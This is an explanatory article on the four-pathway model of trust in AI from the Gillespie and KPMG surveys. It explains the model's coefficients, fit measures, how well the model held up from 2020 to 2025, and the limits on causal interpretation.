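# The four pathways to trust in AI: the explanatory model of the Gillespie and KPMG surveys

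## What is the four-pathway model, and where did it come from?

The four-pathway model is a statistical explanation of why some people trust artificial intelligence more than others. Nicole Gillespie, then a professor of management at the University of Queensland, published it in 2023 with colleagues there and with KPMG Australia, part of the international accounting and consulting network. They fitted it to survey responses from 17,193 people in 17 countries.

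In the model, four sets of beliefs predict how much a person trusts AI systems, and trust predicts how much that person accepts them. The team calls each link between a set of beliefs and trust a pathway. The institutional pathway links trust to the belief that current laws and safeguards are enough, and to confidence in the organizations that develop, use and govern AI. The motivational pathway links trust to the benefits people expect from AI. In the uncertainty reduction pathway, the only negative one, people who worry more about AI's risks trust it less. The knowledge pathway links trust to people's sense that they understand AI and can use digital technology. The team's reports call the variables behind these links "drivers" of trust, meaning that they predict trust, not necessarily that they cause it.

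### Trust, perceived trustworthiness and acceptance

The team explains its idea of trust most fully in a literature review by Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another party, which may be an AI system. A passenger in a self-driving car is vulnerable in this sense, and so is an applicant whose file an algorithm assesses. The review argues that accepting vulnerability without positive expectations is hope or blind faith.

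In the surveys, vulnerability means relying on an AI system's output or sharing data with it. The team's first survey, reported in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020), measured both in Australia with eight questions on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". About 40% of Australians were unwilling to rely on AI output, and 45% were unwilling to share information with an AI system.

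Perceived trustworthiness is the belief that a system is able, beneficial and operated with integrity. This belief can differ greatly from the system's actual qualities. In one experiment in the literature review, teams playing a large street game regularly mistrusted automated advice that was entirely accurate, and often ignored it. Behaviour can also differ from belief, as another experiment found that users may follow instructions from a system they consider untrustworthy.

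Acceptance is the extent to which people accept, approve of and embrace the use of AI. It requires less than trust does, because someone can put up with AI in society without handing over any data. The Australian figures support this. Only 31% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems in general, but 42% accepted AI, 28% tolerated it, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it.

### The 2023 survey

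*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, has the same title as the Australian report but describes a much larger study. In September and October 2022, the team surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 17 countries, using panels run by the survey company Qualtrics. Four of the countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa, are emerging economies that the team groups as the BICS countries. The panels include only people who are online and have signed up to answer questionnaires, so in a country such as India the sample probably misses a good part of the population.

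The fieldwork closed a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so respondents had in mind AI as it was before such chatbots became familiar. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues later studied the subject again in 47 countries in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The team behind the 2023 study randomly assigned each respondent to answer questions about one of five uses of AI: healthcare, security, human resources, recommender systems (the software that suggests films or products) or AI in general. Differences in trust between, say, the healthcare and human resources groups therefore reflect the use rather than the kind of people in each group. The team did not assign the drivers of trust, such as beliefs about safeguards or benefits, so differences in trust linked to those beliefs may reflect other differences between the people who hold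 them.

The university's team was Gillespie, Caitlin Curtis, Steve Lockey and Javad Khazaei Pool, and the fifth author was Ali Akbari of KPMG Australia. The money came from an Australian government research grant to the university's AI Collaboratory and a grant attached to the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, which Gillespie held. The university says its team led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. KPMG sells advice on AI to organisations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, which matters when reading the reports' recommendations.

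### How to read the model's numbers

The 2023 model is a structural equation model, and an invented survey about tap water is enough to show how one works. Suppose a researcher wants to know how far the residents of a town trust their water. No single question captures that, so the researcher asks three: would you drink it unfiltered, cook with it, give it to a baby? The answers tend to rise and fall together, and the researcher takes what they have in common as the resident's trust. This common part is a latent variable, something nobody observes directly and the method infers from several answers. The researcher measures two possible drivers in the same way: belief that the water inspectors do their job, and worry about old pipes. A structural equation model estimates all these latent variables and, at the same time, the relations between them. The result might look like this:

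trust = 0.5 × belief in inspectors − 0.2 × worry about pipes + remainder

Every variable here is measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. The numbers 0.5 and −0.2 are standardised coefficients, which the team's reports write as B. If two residents worry equally about pipes, but one's belief in the inspectors is one standard deviation higher, the equation predicts that this resident's trust will be half a standard deviation higher. If trust has a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, the predicted gap is 0.6 points.

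Variance explained is the share of the differences between residents that the drivers jointly account for. Suppose that people who believe in the inspectors also worry a little less, with a correlation of −0.3 between the two drivers. The share is then

0.5² + (−0.2)² + 2 × 0.5 × (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.35

or 35%. The other 65% lies in the remainder, which holds everything the researcher did not ask about.

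The strength of an indirect link is the product of the coefficients along the chain. If belief in inspectors predicts trust in tap water with a coefficient of 0.5, and trust predicts how much tap water people drink with a coefficient of 0.4, the link from belief in inspectors through trust to drinking is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The four-pathway model has the same structure, with acceptance of AI at the end of the chain.

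### The models of 2020 and 2021

The chain from beliefs through trust to acceptance is older than the four pathways. Lockey and colleagues first estimated it on 2,575 Australians, whom they surveyed between 24 June and 21 July 2020. They used path analysis, a simpler relative of the structural equation model that works with the scores people give and does not estimate latent variables behind them. Four drivers predicted trust:

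- *Current safeguards*: the belief that existing regulations, laws and safeguards are enough to make AI use safe. About a third of Australians held it.
- *AI uncertainty*: the belief that AI's effect on society is unpredictable.
- *Job impact*: agreement with one statement, that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. Only 18% agreed.
- *Familiarity*: the feeling that one understands how and when AI is used, together with experience of using it.

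The last driver is worded as a feeling of understanding, which can differ from actual understanding. In the same survey, 78% of Australians used social media, but 59% did not know that social media apps use AI.

Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis estimated the model again for a 2021 report on five countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They again used path analysis, with data from 6,054 people surveyed in 2020.

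| Link | Australian report, 2020 (B) | Five-country report, 2021 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards → trust | .50 | .55 |
| Job impact → trust | .17 | .20 |
| Familiarity → trust | .13 | .12 |
| AI uncertainty → trust | −.20 | −.08 |
| Trust → acceptance | .44 | .47 |

Belief in current safeguards is by far the strongest driver in both models. Multiplying its link to trust by trust's link to acceptance gives an indirect link of about .22 in Australia and .26 across the five countries. The order of the weaker drivers is less consistent. AI uncertainty was the second strongest driver in the Australian model and the weakest in the five-country one, although the team collected both sets of data in the same year.

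The term "pathway" is the team's interpretation of the statistics, a way of grouping drivers under a heading. It developed gradually. In *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence*, an article for general readers about the 2020 survey, Curtis and Gillespie drew three practical lessons: strengthen regulation, live up to people's expectations of trustworthy AI, and improve AI literacy. The team named three pathways to trust in the conclusion of the 2021 report and added the fourth in the 2023 model.

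### The theory behind the pathways

The literature review doesn't name any pathways, but it contains most of the reasoning behind them. Lockey and colleagues searched for work published since 2000 and kept 102 articles. Of these, 58 reported data, including 47 experiments. Much of this research concerned the properties of particular systems, such as whether a system can explain itself, how accurate it is and how human it seems. A survey about AI in general can't easily vary these properties, and the four-pathway model mostly leaves them out. The model draws on the more general parts of the review.

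The motivational pathway follows from the definition of trust. If trust requires good reasons, a person must expect a system to be useful or valuable before accepting any exposure to it.

The review holds that trust is relevant only where misplaced trust would bring loss or harm, so some risk is a condition of trust, even though risk can also undermine it. An end user may be treated unfairly or lose control of personal data, a doctor may lose skills by relying too much on AI, and a whole society may face mass surveillance. The review considers understanding and reducing these vulnerabilities central to building trust, and the uncertainty reduction pathway is based on this idea. The review found little data on this pathway for privacy, where most of the work was conceptual. One study it cites found that people with few privacy concerns about autonomous vehicles were more likely to trust them.

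For the remaining two pathways, the review offers what it calls generic mechanisms, familiarity and governance, which might help with any of the problems it describes. Several experimental and survey studies found that people with experience of AI systems trusted them more. But the review also cites research in which experts were less willing than novices to trust AI, so knowledge need not increase trust. Support for governance came mainly from scholars' arguments that proper controls on the development and use of AI are necessary for trust. The survey evidence that the review adds is "a recent national survey" whose main result matches that of the team's own Australian report. The institutional pathway therefore had the least independent evidence when the team began, although it has the largest coefficient in the early models.

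### What changed by 2023

The early models had no general measure of two things in this theory, the benefits people expect from AI and the risks they fear. The job question touched on both, since people could expect AI to create jobs or destroy them, but it covered only one area of life and combined benefit and risk in a single answer. In 2023 the team dropped job impact and added expected benefits and perceived risks as separate drivers. It also added technology efficacy, a person's sense of being able to use digital technology, to the knowledge pathway, alongside felt understanding of AI. The institutional pathway now included confidence in the organisations behind AI as well as belief in laws and safeguards.

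The four-pathway model places expected benefits before trust, but other researchers have arranged the same ideas differently. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), which the 2023 report cites as earlier evidence that trust predicts acceptance, includes a path analysis of college students' answers about voice assistants. In that model, usefulness comes after trust, and trust predicted the intention to use the assistants partly through perceived usefulness. Both orders are plausible. People may trust a tool because it helps them, or expect help from it because they trust it.

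The method and the sample changed along with the drivers. The 2021 report used path analysis in five rich Western countries, while the later report used a structural equation model in 17 countries, including the BICS economies. These changes limit what can be learned by comparing coefficients between the two reports. A standardised coefficient is estimated with the other drivers in the model held fixed, so after expected benefits are added, the coefficient for current safeguards measures something somewhat different from what it measured in 2021. If it moves away from .55, the cause may be the new drivers, the new method or the twelve additional countries, even if people's views of the law haven't changed.

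## How strong is the 2023 evidence for each pathway?

In the 2023 model, belief in institutions is the strongest driver of trust in AI, as belief in safeguards was in the two earlier models. Expected benefits come second. Knowledge of AI and concern about risks have far weaker links to trust. The last column of the table gives each driver's indirect link to acceptance, which is its coefficient multiplied by .87, the coefficient for the link from trust to acceptance.

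| Pathway | Driver | Link to trust (B) | Indirect link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief in safeguards, confidence in organisations | .50 | .44 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits | .37 | .32 |
| Uncertainty reduction | Perceived risks | −.14 | −.12 |
| Knowledge | Felt understanding, technology efficacy | .12 | .10 |

Suppose two people expect the same benefits from AI, see the same risks and know the same amount about it, but one has institutional confidence one standard deviation higher. The model predicts that this person's trust will be .50 standard deviations higher and their acceptance .44 standard deviations higher (.50 × .87).

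The model includes 17,134 people, all but 59 of the survey's respondents, so sampling error is tiny and chance is very unlikely to explain even the coefficient of .12. Interpreting each coefficient is harder, because its meaning depends on what the team measured and how well the survey's other results agree with it.

### The institutional pathway

The institutional pathway is based on the reasoning that few people can inspect an AI system, so they have to rely on institutions. A patient whose doctor uses AI, for example, can't check how often it errs or where the medical records go, and has to rely on lawmakers, regulators and the hospital to have done so. The team measured this pathway by asking people whether current regulations, laws and safeguards make AI use safe, and how much confidence they have in government and commercial organisations to develop, use and govern AI.

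Other answers in the survey fit this reasoning. Gillespie and colleagues report in their summary of the 2023 results that people had more faith in AI's accuracy and helpfulness than in its safety, security, fairness and respect for privacy. Users can judge to some extent whether a system is helpful, but they can rarely see how it handles their data, so they depend on laws and organisations to protect it.

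Only two in five respondents considered current safeguards sufficient, and 71% expected AI to be regulated. A third had little or no confidence in government and commercial organisations, while 76% to 82% were confident in universities, research institutions and defence organisations.

Trust in AI was mostly higher in countries where more people thought the safeguards were adequate. In India and China, 74% to 80% of people thought they were adequate, and most people trusted AI. In Japan and South Korea, only 13% to 17% thought so, and fewer than a quarter of Japanese respondents trusted AI. South Africa fits this pattern less well, because most people there trusted AI although about half lacked confidence in their government to use and govern it.

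Gillespie and colleagues found a strong association between people's general trust in governments, companies and other institutions and their confidence in those institutions to handle AI. Some of the driver's .50 may therefore reflect a general readiness to trust institutions, which people probably had long before they thought about AI.

Three in four respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place, such as accuracy monitoring or an independent ethics review. This supports the institutional pathway only weakly, because people were predicting their own reactions to a list of measures that the team had drawn up. When asked in an open question what would raise their trust, some people answered "nothing". A list of attractive safeguards can hide such refusals, because it is easy to agree that an extra check would help.

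### The motivational pathway

The team asked about two kinds of benefit. "Process" benefits include efficiency, innovation, better use of resources and lower costs, while "people" benefits include better decisions and outcomes for the people concerned. 85% of respondents believed AI brings a range of benefits, and they rated the process benefits higher than the people benefits.

Expecting benefits is not enough for trust. Only 39% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems, and at least 46% expected benefits but were not willing to trust. One reason may be that many process benefits, such as lower costs, go first to the organisation that runs the system, while the people it affects carry part of the risk.

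The balance of benefits and risks matches the level of trust better. Only half of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Most people in the BICS countries, where trust was highest, held this view, while people in Western countries and Japan were particularly unconvinced. However, this balance combines two drivers that the model separates, and the coefficient of .37 applies only to expected benefits, with perceived risks held equal.

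Respondents were randomly assigned to different uses of AI, which provides some further evidence. People trusted AI most in healthcare and least in human resources, where it informs decisions about hiring and promotion. Gillespie and colleagues point to the direct benefit of healthcare AI. This explanation is plausible, but diagnosis and hiring differ in other ways too. People may trust doctors more than human resources departments, or worry more about unfair treatment when they apply for a job.

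### The uncertainty reduction pathway

Worry about AI was common but only weakly linked to trust, with a coefficient of −.14 for perceived risks. About 73% of respondents were concerned about the risks, which included privacy breaches, manipulation, loss of jobs and skills, system failure and the erosion of human rights. Respondents were most often concerned about cybersecurity (84%) and least often about biased outcomes (58%). 61% considered AI's long-term effect on society uncertain.

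This is partly because a coefficient can only reflect differences between people. If every resident of the town in the tap water example worried equally about old pipes, the worry could lower trust across the town, but it wouldn't explain why one resident trusts the water more than another.

A similar pattern seems to hold across countries. People in different countries saw AI's risks in much the same way, with a few local variations. For instance, job loss was also a leading concern in India and South Africa, and system failure in Japan. But trust varied widely. People in the BICS countries trusted AI more than others did without seeing less risk in it.

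In *Trust in AI*, a book chapter based on the same 17,193 responses, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) find low trust, especially in advanced economies, and attribute it to concerns about risk that all the countries share. Such concerns may well lower trust in general, but they can't explain why Finns trust AI less than Brazilians do, because Brazilians have them too. Expected benefits and belief in safeguards vary much more between countries, so they are better candidates for explaining the difference.

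The coefficient also excludes any effect that worry has on trust through the other drivers. Fear of data theft may lead someone to consider the law inadequate, and the model then counts part of that fear's effect under the institutional pathway. The figure of −.14 describes how much worry matters among people with similar views of safeguards, benefits and their own knowledge.

### The knowledge pathway

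The team asked people how well they understood AI before giving them a definition of it. Half felt that they didn't understand AI, or when and how organisations use it. Although 87% used social media, 45% didn't know that it relies on AI. These figures may overstate how well people understand AI, since 49% of the sample had a university education and the team matched its samples to national populations only on age, gender and region.

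The pathway combines people's sense of how well they understand AI with technology efficacy. Its coefficient of .12 is the smallest of the four, and smaller than one might expect if people feared AI because they didn't understand it and information would calm them.

The correlations in the 2023 report count against this theory. How much people felt they knew about AI correlated at .37 with perceived benefits but only .04 with perceived risks. If understanding AI made people less worried, the second correlation would be clearly negative. People who felt well informed expected more benefits from AI but were about as worried as everyone else. Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern among younger people, managers and people with a university education, who saw more benefits than others but no fewer risks.

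Because the model holds expected benefits fixed, the .12 coefficient for knowledge leaves out any trust that people gain because learning about AI leads them to expect more from it. If learning has this effect, .12 understates how much knowledge matters. But people who are already enthusiastic about AI may instead take more trouble to learn about it.

The link between knowledge and trust is so weak that other factors can easily outweigh it. This may explain why Finns scored high on knowledge of AI, yet fewer than a quarter of them were willing to trust it. If the average Finn knew half a standard deviation more about AI than the average respondent, the model would predict extra trust of 0.5 × .12 = .06 standard deviations. Institutional confidence just .12 standard deviations below average would cancel this out, since .12 × .50 is also .06.

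A plausible explanation for Finland's low trust in AI is that Finns have little confidence in institutions and in AI's benefits, since most people in Western countries doubted the safeguards and many doubted that the benefits outweighed the risks. Or well-informed Finns may judge AI more critically, as experts did in some of the research the team reviewed in 2021. One country's averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that a well-informed public can still distrust AI.

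### From trust to acceptance

The link from trust to acceptance, at .87, is the strongest in the model. It was .47 in the 2021 report, but the newer method removes some of the random error in people's answers, which tends to make such links stronger. Trust also accounts for nearly all of the model's ability to predict acceptance. Alone, it would explain about 76% (.87²) of the differences between people in acceptance, and the whole model explains 74%.

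The model explains 84% of the variance in trust. Guessing the average for everyone would typically be off by one standard deviation. The model reduces this typical error to .40 standard deviations (the square root of the unexplained .16), which is very close for a survey of attitudes.

The 84% figure is stronger evidence for the four drivers together than for any one of them. The squares of the coefficients are .25, .14, .02 and .01, which add up to .42. The other half of the 84% comes from correlations between the drivers, so it can't be assigned to any single pathway. Most of it arises because people with confidence in institutions also tend to expect benefits from AI.

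Among people who hold the same beliefs about AI, demographic differences have almost no effect on trust (only .01 to .02). Younger people, managers and the university-educated do trust AI more overall, but this can be explained by differences in their beliefs. For example, a young manager may trust AI more than a retired labourer because the manager expects more benefits and has more faith in the safeguards.

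### How well the model fits the data

A model can predict trust closely and still get wrong how people's other answers relate to one another. Researchers therefore check a structural equation model's fit, which is how closely the correlations it implies match those in the data. Liu, Liu and Okech (2026) describe the usual measures of fit and their common benchmarks in *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA*.

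| Measure | 2023 model | What it measures | Common benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 46,803.72 | Whether the model matches the data exactly | Formal significance test |
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | .93 | Improvement on a baseline model, usually one in which all answers are unrelated | .95 or higher |
| Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) | .93 | The same, with a penalty for complexity | .95 or higher |
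| Standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) | .06 | Typical gap between actual and implied correlations | .08 or lower |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | .04 | Misfit per degree of freedom | .06 or lower |

A model's degrees of freedom are the number of relations in the data left to test it after researchers estimate its coefficients. The 2023 model has 1,740, which implies about 60 variables. It fails the test of exact fit because chi-square would be close to 1,740 if the model were exactly right, and it is about 27 times as large.

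The large sample makes this failure look far worse than it is, because chi-square grows with the number of respondents. With the same degree of misfit, a survey of 1,000 people would produce a value of about 4,400. That is still well above 1,740, so sample size is only part of the reason for the failure.

RMSEA corrects for both the sample size and the degrees of freedom:

√[(46,803.72 − 1,740) ÷ (1,740 × 17,133)] = .039

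or .04 after rounding. This is comfortably within the benchmark, as is the SRMR of .06. An SRMR of that size means that where two answers have a correlation of .40, the model might typically imply .34 or .46.

The 2023 model's CFI and TLI both fall slightly short of .95. Some researchers accept lower values. *The effect of parental achievement pressure and self-regulated learning on school adjustment*, for example, treats values above .90 as acceptable and values above .95 as excellent. By that standard, the model is acceptable on both indices.

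There are good reasons not to rely heavily on either threshold. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, argue that such thresholds hold only for models similar to those in the simulations that produced them. Liu and colleagues calculate separate thresholds for different situations by simulating data from a known model and seeing which values a correct analysis produces. Their simulations used 15 survey questions and at most 1,000 respondents, so their thresholds don't transfer to a model with about 60 variables and 17,134 people. A CFI of .93 is reasonable evidence that the model approximates people's answers, but without similar simulations for a model of that size, it can't show whether the remaining misfit is harmless.

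## Did the model hold up, and does it show what causes trust?

The model held up well as a description of how people's answers are related. When the team estimated it again in 2025, with nearly three times as many people, institutional beliefs were still the strongest driver of trust and expected benefits still came second. The evidence that these beliefs cause trust is much weaker. Each person answered all the questions in one sitting, some of the questions overlap, and between 2022 and 2024 trust fell while the average view of safeguards stayed the same.

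### The 2025 model

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including all 17 from the previous survey. They did so between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, about two years after the release of ChatGPT. The model uses the answers of 46,524 people and pools all the countries and all the uses of AI that the team asked about.

The model explains 79% of the variance in trust and 72% of the variance in acceptance, slightly less than in 2023. It fits the data about as well as it did then. The CFI and TLI are both .94, the RMSEA is .03 and the SRMR is .07. Three of these four measures improved by .01 and one worsened by .01.

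The 2023 model linked every driver to acceptance only through trust. The 2025 model adds direct paths, so a driver can predict acceptance even among people who trust AI equally. A driver's total link to acceptance is now the sum of its route through trust and its direct path. For the institutional pathway, the route through trust is .62 × .43 = .27, and adding the direct path of .17 gives .44.

| Pathway | Link to trust, 2025 (B) | Direct link to acceptance, 2025 | Total link to acceptance, 2025 | Total link to acceptance, 2023 |
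|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | .62 | .17 | .44 | .44 |
| Motivational | .23 | .22 | .32 | .32 |
| Uncertainty reduction | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 | −.12 |
| Knowledge | .11 | .12 | .17 | .10 |

The two largest totals are the same to two decimal places, even though the 2025 survey covered 30 more countries and people had encountered chatbots in the meantime. The two smaller totals swapped order. One likely reason is that the team measured knowledge more fully in 2025. They added AI training and a short test of whether people know that social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. They also asked about using AI tools, where the 2023 survey had asked about digital technology in general.

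The link from trust to acceptance fell from .87 to .43. The drop probably reflects a change in the model more than a change in the public, because a model without direct paths to acceptance has to route every driver's effect through trust. Gillespie and colleagues describe trust as a central mechanism through which the other drivers affect acceptance. That description fits the institutional pathway, where about 60% of the total effect runs through trust, but it fits expected benefits and knowledge less well, since the share for each is only about 30%. Many people seem to accept AI because it is useful, whether or not they would rely on it themselves. The survey percentages are consistent with this, as 72% of respondents accepted AI at least moderately but only 46% were willing to trust it.

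The team takes the similarity of the two models as a sign of robustness. The similarity makes it unlikely that the 2023 pattern was limited to the 17 countries surveyed or to the time before ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that the questions were sound, because the same researchers asked similar questions in both surveys, and any flaw in them would reappear.

### Do the questions measure separate things?

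A driver can only explain trust if it is something other than trust. In the 2025 survey the two are hard to keep apart.

The team measured belief in safeguards with four statements. One is that current law helps ensure that the use of AI is safe, and another is that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with it. The measure of trust covers both willingness to rely on AI or share data with it and perceived trustworthiness, which includes the belief that AI is safe and secure to use. Someone who thinks AI is unsafe is unlikely to agree that the law makes it safe, and feeling comfortable with AI is close to trusting it. Some of the .62 may therefore come from overlap between the two sets of questions.

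The motivational pathway has a milder version of this problem. Perceived trustworthiness includes the belief that AI provides a helpful service, and the expected benefits include better outcomes for people and greater effectiveness.

The team's decision to combine trust with perceived trustworthiness is defensible. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude that the two are distinct, but that questionnaires often mix them and that separating them fully may be neither easy nor desirable. In the 2025 survey, trust and perceived trustworthiness correlate at .79. Still, more people considered AI trustworthy (58%) than were willing to trust it (46%), and a model of the combined score can't show which of the two a driver is linked to.

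The drivers also overlap with one another. As in the tap water example, the variance explained is the sum of the squared coefficients plus a term for each pair of correlated drivers. For 2025 the squares add up to .62² + .23² + (−.08)² + .11² = .46. The model explains .79, so the pairs must supply the other .33. Suppose, to keep things simple, that perceived risks are unrelated to the other drivers and that the remaining three all correlate equally. Then

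2 × (.62 × .23 + .62 × .11 + .23 × .11) × correlation = .33

and the correlation is about .7. The 2023 coefficients, whose squares add up to .42 against .84 explained, give nearly the same answer.

With correlations that high, few people have great confidence in institutions but expect little from AI, or the reverse. The model relies on those few to estimate how much each driver contributes, so a small change in the questions can shift the estimates. This may be why the institutional coefficient rose from .50 to .62 between the surveys and the motivational one fell from .37 to .23, while their sum barely changed, from .87 to .85. The evidence that the two drivers together predict trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much each contributes.

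### One model for 47 countries

Another problem with pooling the countries is that a score of 5 out of 7 may not mean the same in Nigeria as in Finland. Gillespie and colleagues had professional translators put each questionnaire into the local language and others translate it back into English. They also checked that answers within each scale were consistent with one another, with reliability scores (Cronbach's alpha) from .81 to .96. These steps guard against mistranslation and incoherent scales, but they don't show whether a scale works the same way in every country. Researchers check that with a test of measurement invariance, which examines whether each question has the same relation to the underlying attitude across countries.

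The pooled model could link trust to belief in safeguards because people in some countries agree more readily with whatever they read, and so score high on both. The report's country averages allow a rough check. Across the 47 countries, average trust correlates at about .9 with belief in safeguards, about .7 with expected benefits and about −.3 with concern about risks. A general habit of giving high answers should have pushed the last figure up too. Trust is high in India, yet only 48% of people there said AI needs regulation, compared with 86% in Finland. A readiness to agree is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

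The correlation of .9 is still a reason to treat the .62 with caution. Countries differ in wealth, politics and media, any of which might raise both trust in AI and satisfaction with the law. A model that pools everyone mixes these differences between countries with differences between people in the same country, who live under the same laws.

### Does belief in safeguards cause trust?

The team states in its notes on method that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred", because people reported on themselves at a single point in time. In the chapter on the model, the team is less cautious, writing that AI literacy "influences" trust and that benefits "foster" it. Readers tend to repeat these causal claims. According to iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, a trade-press article on the 2023 report, low trust among Australians was "driven largely by"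 a perceived lack of safeguards.

The statistics can't show which way the causation runs. In the tap water example, suppose the researcher measures only belief in the inspectors and trust in the water, and finds a correlation of .5. The coefficient is .5 whether the equation predicts trust from belief or belief from trust, so the researcher has to choose which way the arrow points. A larger model still requires this choice, and a good fit doesn't show that the choice was right, because models with some arrows reversed can fit the same data equally well.

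Other researchers have reversed the order. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* placed usefulness after trust in its first study, which looked at students and voice assistants. The reversed order also worked in its second study, which covered smart technologies in general and used a representative sample of Americans.

Trust could also lead to belief in safeguards, because people who find AI reliable may conclude that somebody must be regulating it properly. One result makes this more plausible. In the survey, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% considered the current rules and safeguards sufficient. Even if the other 17% were all satisfied, at least 26% of respondents must have judged the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any such law, regulation or policy.

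A defender of the institutional pathway can reply that people normally trust institutions without knowing their rules. Air passengers rarely know the aviation rules, but they board the plane partly because they assume that competent people wrote and enforce them. This is plausible, and it would mean that belief in safeguards does cause trust. But that belief would rest on a general impression of the authorities, so a new law might do little to change it.

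The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the survey. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in the countries the Act covers were no more aware of AI regulation, and no more satisfied with it, than people in other advanced economies. They point out that the first practical obligations began only in February 2025, after the fieldwork. The result therefore can't show whether enforcement would raise trust, only that a major law can pass without changing public opinion of the safeguards, at least for some months.

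A third possibility is that neither belief causes the other. An optimistic view of technology, or a general readiness to trust, could make someone think well of AI, its benefits and its regulators. We would then expect high correlations between the drivers, but they would also arise if the drivers influenced one another.

Random assignment avoids these problems, but Gillespie and colleagues used it, as in 2022, only to decide which use of AI each respondent was asked about. In the healthcare group, 52% were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% in the human resources group, and healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. What AI is used for therefore clearly affects trust. To test the institutional pathway in the same way, researchers would have to vary what people believe about safeguards. For instance, they could tell a random half of respondents about a law that already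 protects them, then compare how much the two halves trust AI.

### Trust rose and fell while views of safeguards stayed level

On average, trust and belief in safeguards have not moved together over time, as they should tend to if belief in safeguards were the main cause of changes in trust. Trust rose between 2020 and 2022, according to the team's 2023 report, while views of safeguards and confidence in institutions did not. Trust fell over the next two years, again without a change in the average view of safeguards.

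| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Belief in current safeguards (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Concern about risks (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Felt knowledge of AI (1–5) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Worry about AI (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Expected benefits didn't change in most countries. That leaves perceived risks as the only driver in the model that moved in the direction that would lower trust, and its coefficient is the smallest of the four. Suppose a standard deviation is 1 point on the risk scale and 1.5 points on the trust scale. The 0.1-point rise in concern then predicts a fall in trust of 0.1 × .08 × 1.5, or about 0.01 points, whereas willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.3 points.

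The results for individual countries don't support the prediction either. In Germany, both belief in safeguards and willingness to rely on AI fell, as the model predicts. But in Japan, satisfaction with the safeguards rose slightly while the share of people willing to rely on AI halved, from 43% to 21%. In South Korea, satisfaction rose much more (from 3.4 to 4.0), but willingness to rely on AI did not increase. Across the 17 countries, the changes in the two averages correlate at only about .3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few countries.

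Gillespie and colleagues attribute the decline to experience. They argue that as more people used generative AI, more of them encountered its errors and invented facts, and adjusted their trust accordingly. The surveys don't test this explanation, but it is reasonable, since employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% to 67% over the same period. It also lies outside the model, because none of the model's four drivers measures how well AI has performed for the person answering.

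The trends don't refute the model, because it describes why one person trusts AI more than another at a given time. By analogy, a burst pipe could lower a whole town's trust in its water even if residents who believed in the inspectors still trusted it more than those who didn't. Some of the change may also reflect who took part, since each survey questioned different people, from panels supplied by Qualtrics in 2022 and Dynata in 2024. But the trends are evidence against using the coefficients to forecast trust. A government that expected trust to follow the public's opinion of its laws would have been wrong in both periods.

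### Other studies, other rankings

Independent surveys found different factors to be the strongest predictors of trust, largely because they asked about different things. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared 19 factors (six about the person, eight about the AI and five about the context) in a survey of 2,187 Chinese adults in September and October 2023. Beliefs about the AI were the strongest predictors, especially beliefs about its warmth (whether it seems to have good intentions) and competence. These two beliefs also accounted for part of the links between trust and the other factors.

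The four-pathway model could not have produced this result, because its 2025 trust score already included the belief that AI is able and ethically sound. The model therefore counted as part of trust much of what the Chinese study counts as a cause of it. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because institutional beliefs may be the strongest of the drivers the team compared and still matter less than what people think of the AI.

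The Chinese survey has the same weakness as the team's because it also used one questionnaire at one time. Its researchers found that a single common factor accounted for 28.9% of the variance in the answers, below the usual limit of 50%. That rules out a very large shared bias, but a moderate one could still inflate every link to trust.

In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing two of the pathways. They surveyed 11,259 users of AI and other smart technology in the autumn of 2024 and, unlike Gillespie's team, analysed each country separately. Positive attitudes to AI, such as agreeing that it has many beneficial applications, predicted trust in all 12 countries, with coefficients from .21 in Poland to .41 in Finland, which supports the motivational pathway. Confidence in one's ability to learn to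 use AI, which resembles part of the knowledge pathway, had smaller coefficients, from .05 to .20, and did not reliably predict trust in Finland, Ireland or Japan. The pooled knowledge coefficient of .11 may therefore be an average across countries where such confidence predicts trust and others where it hardly does.

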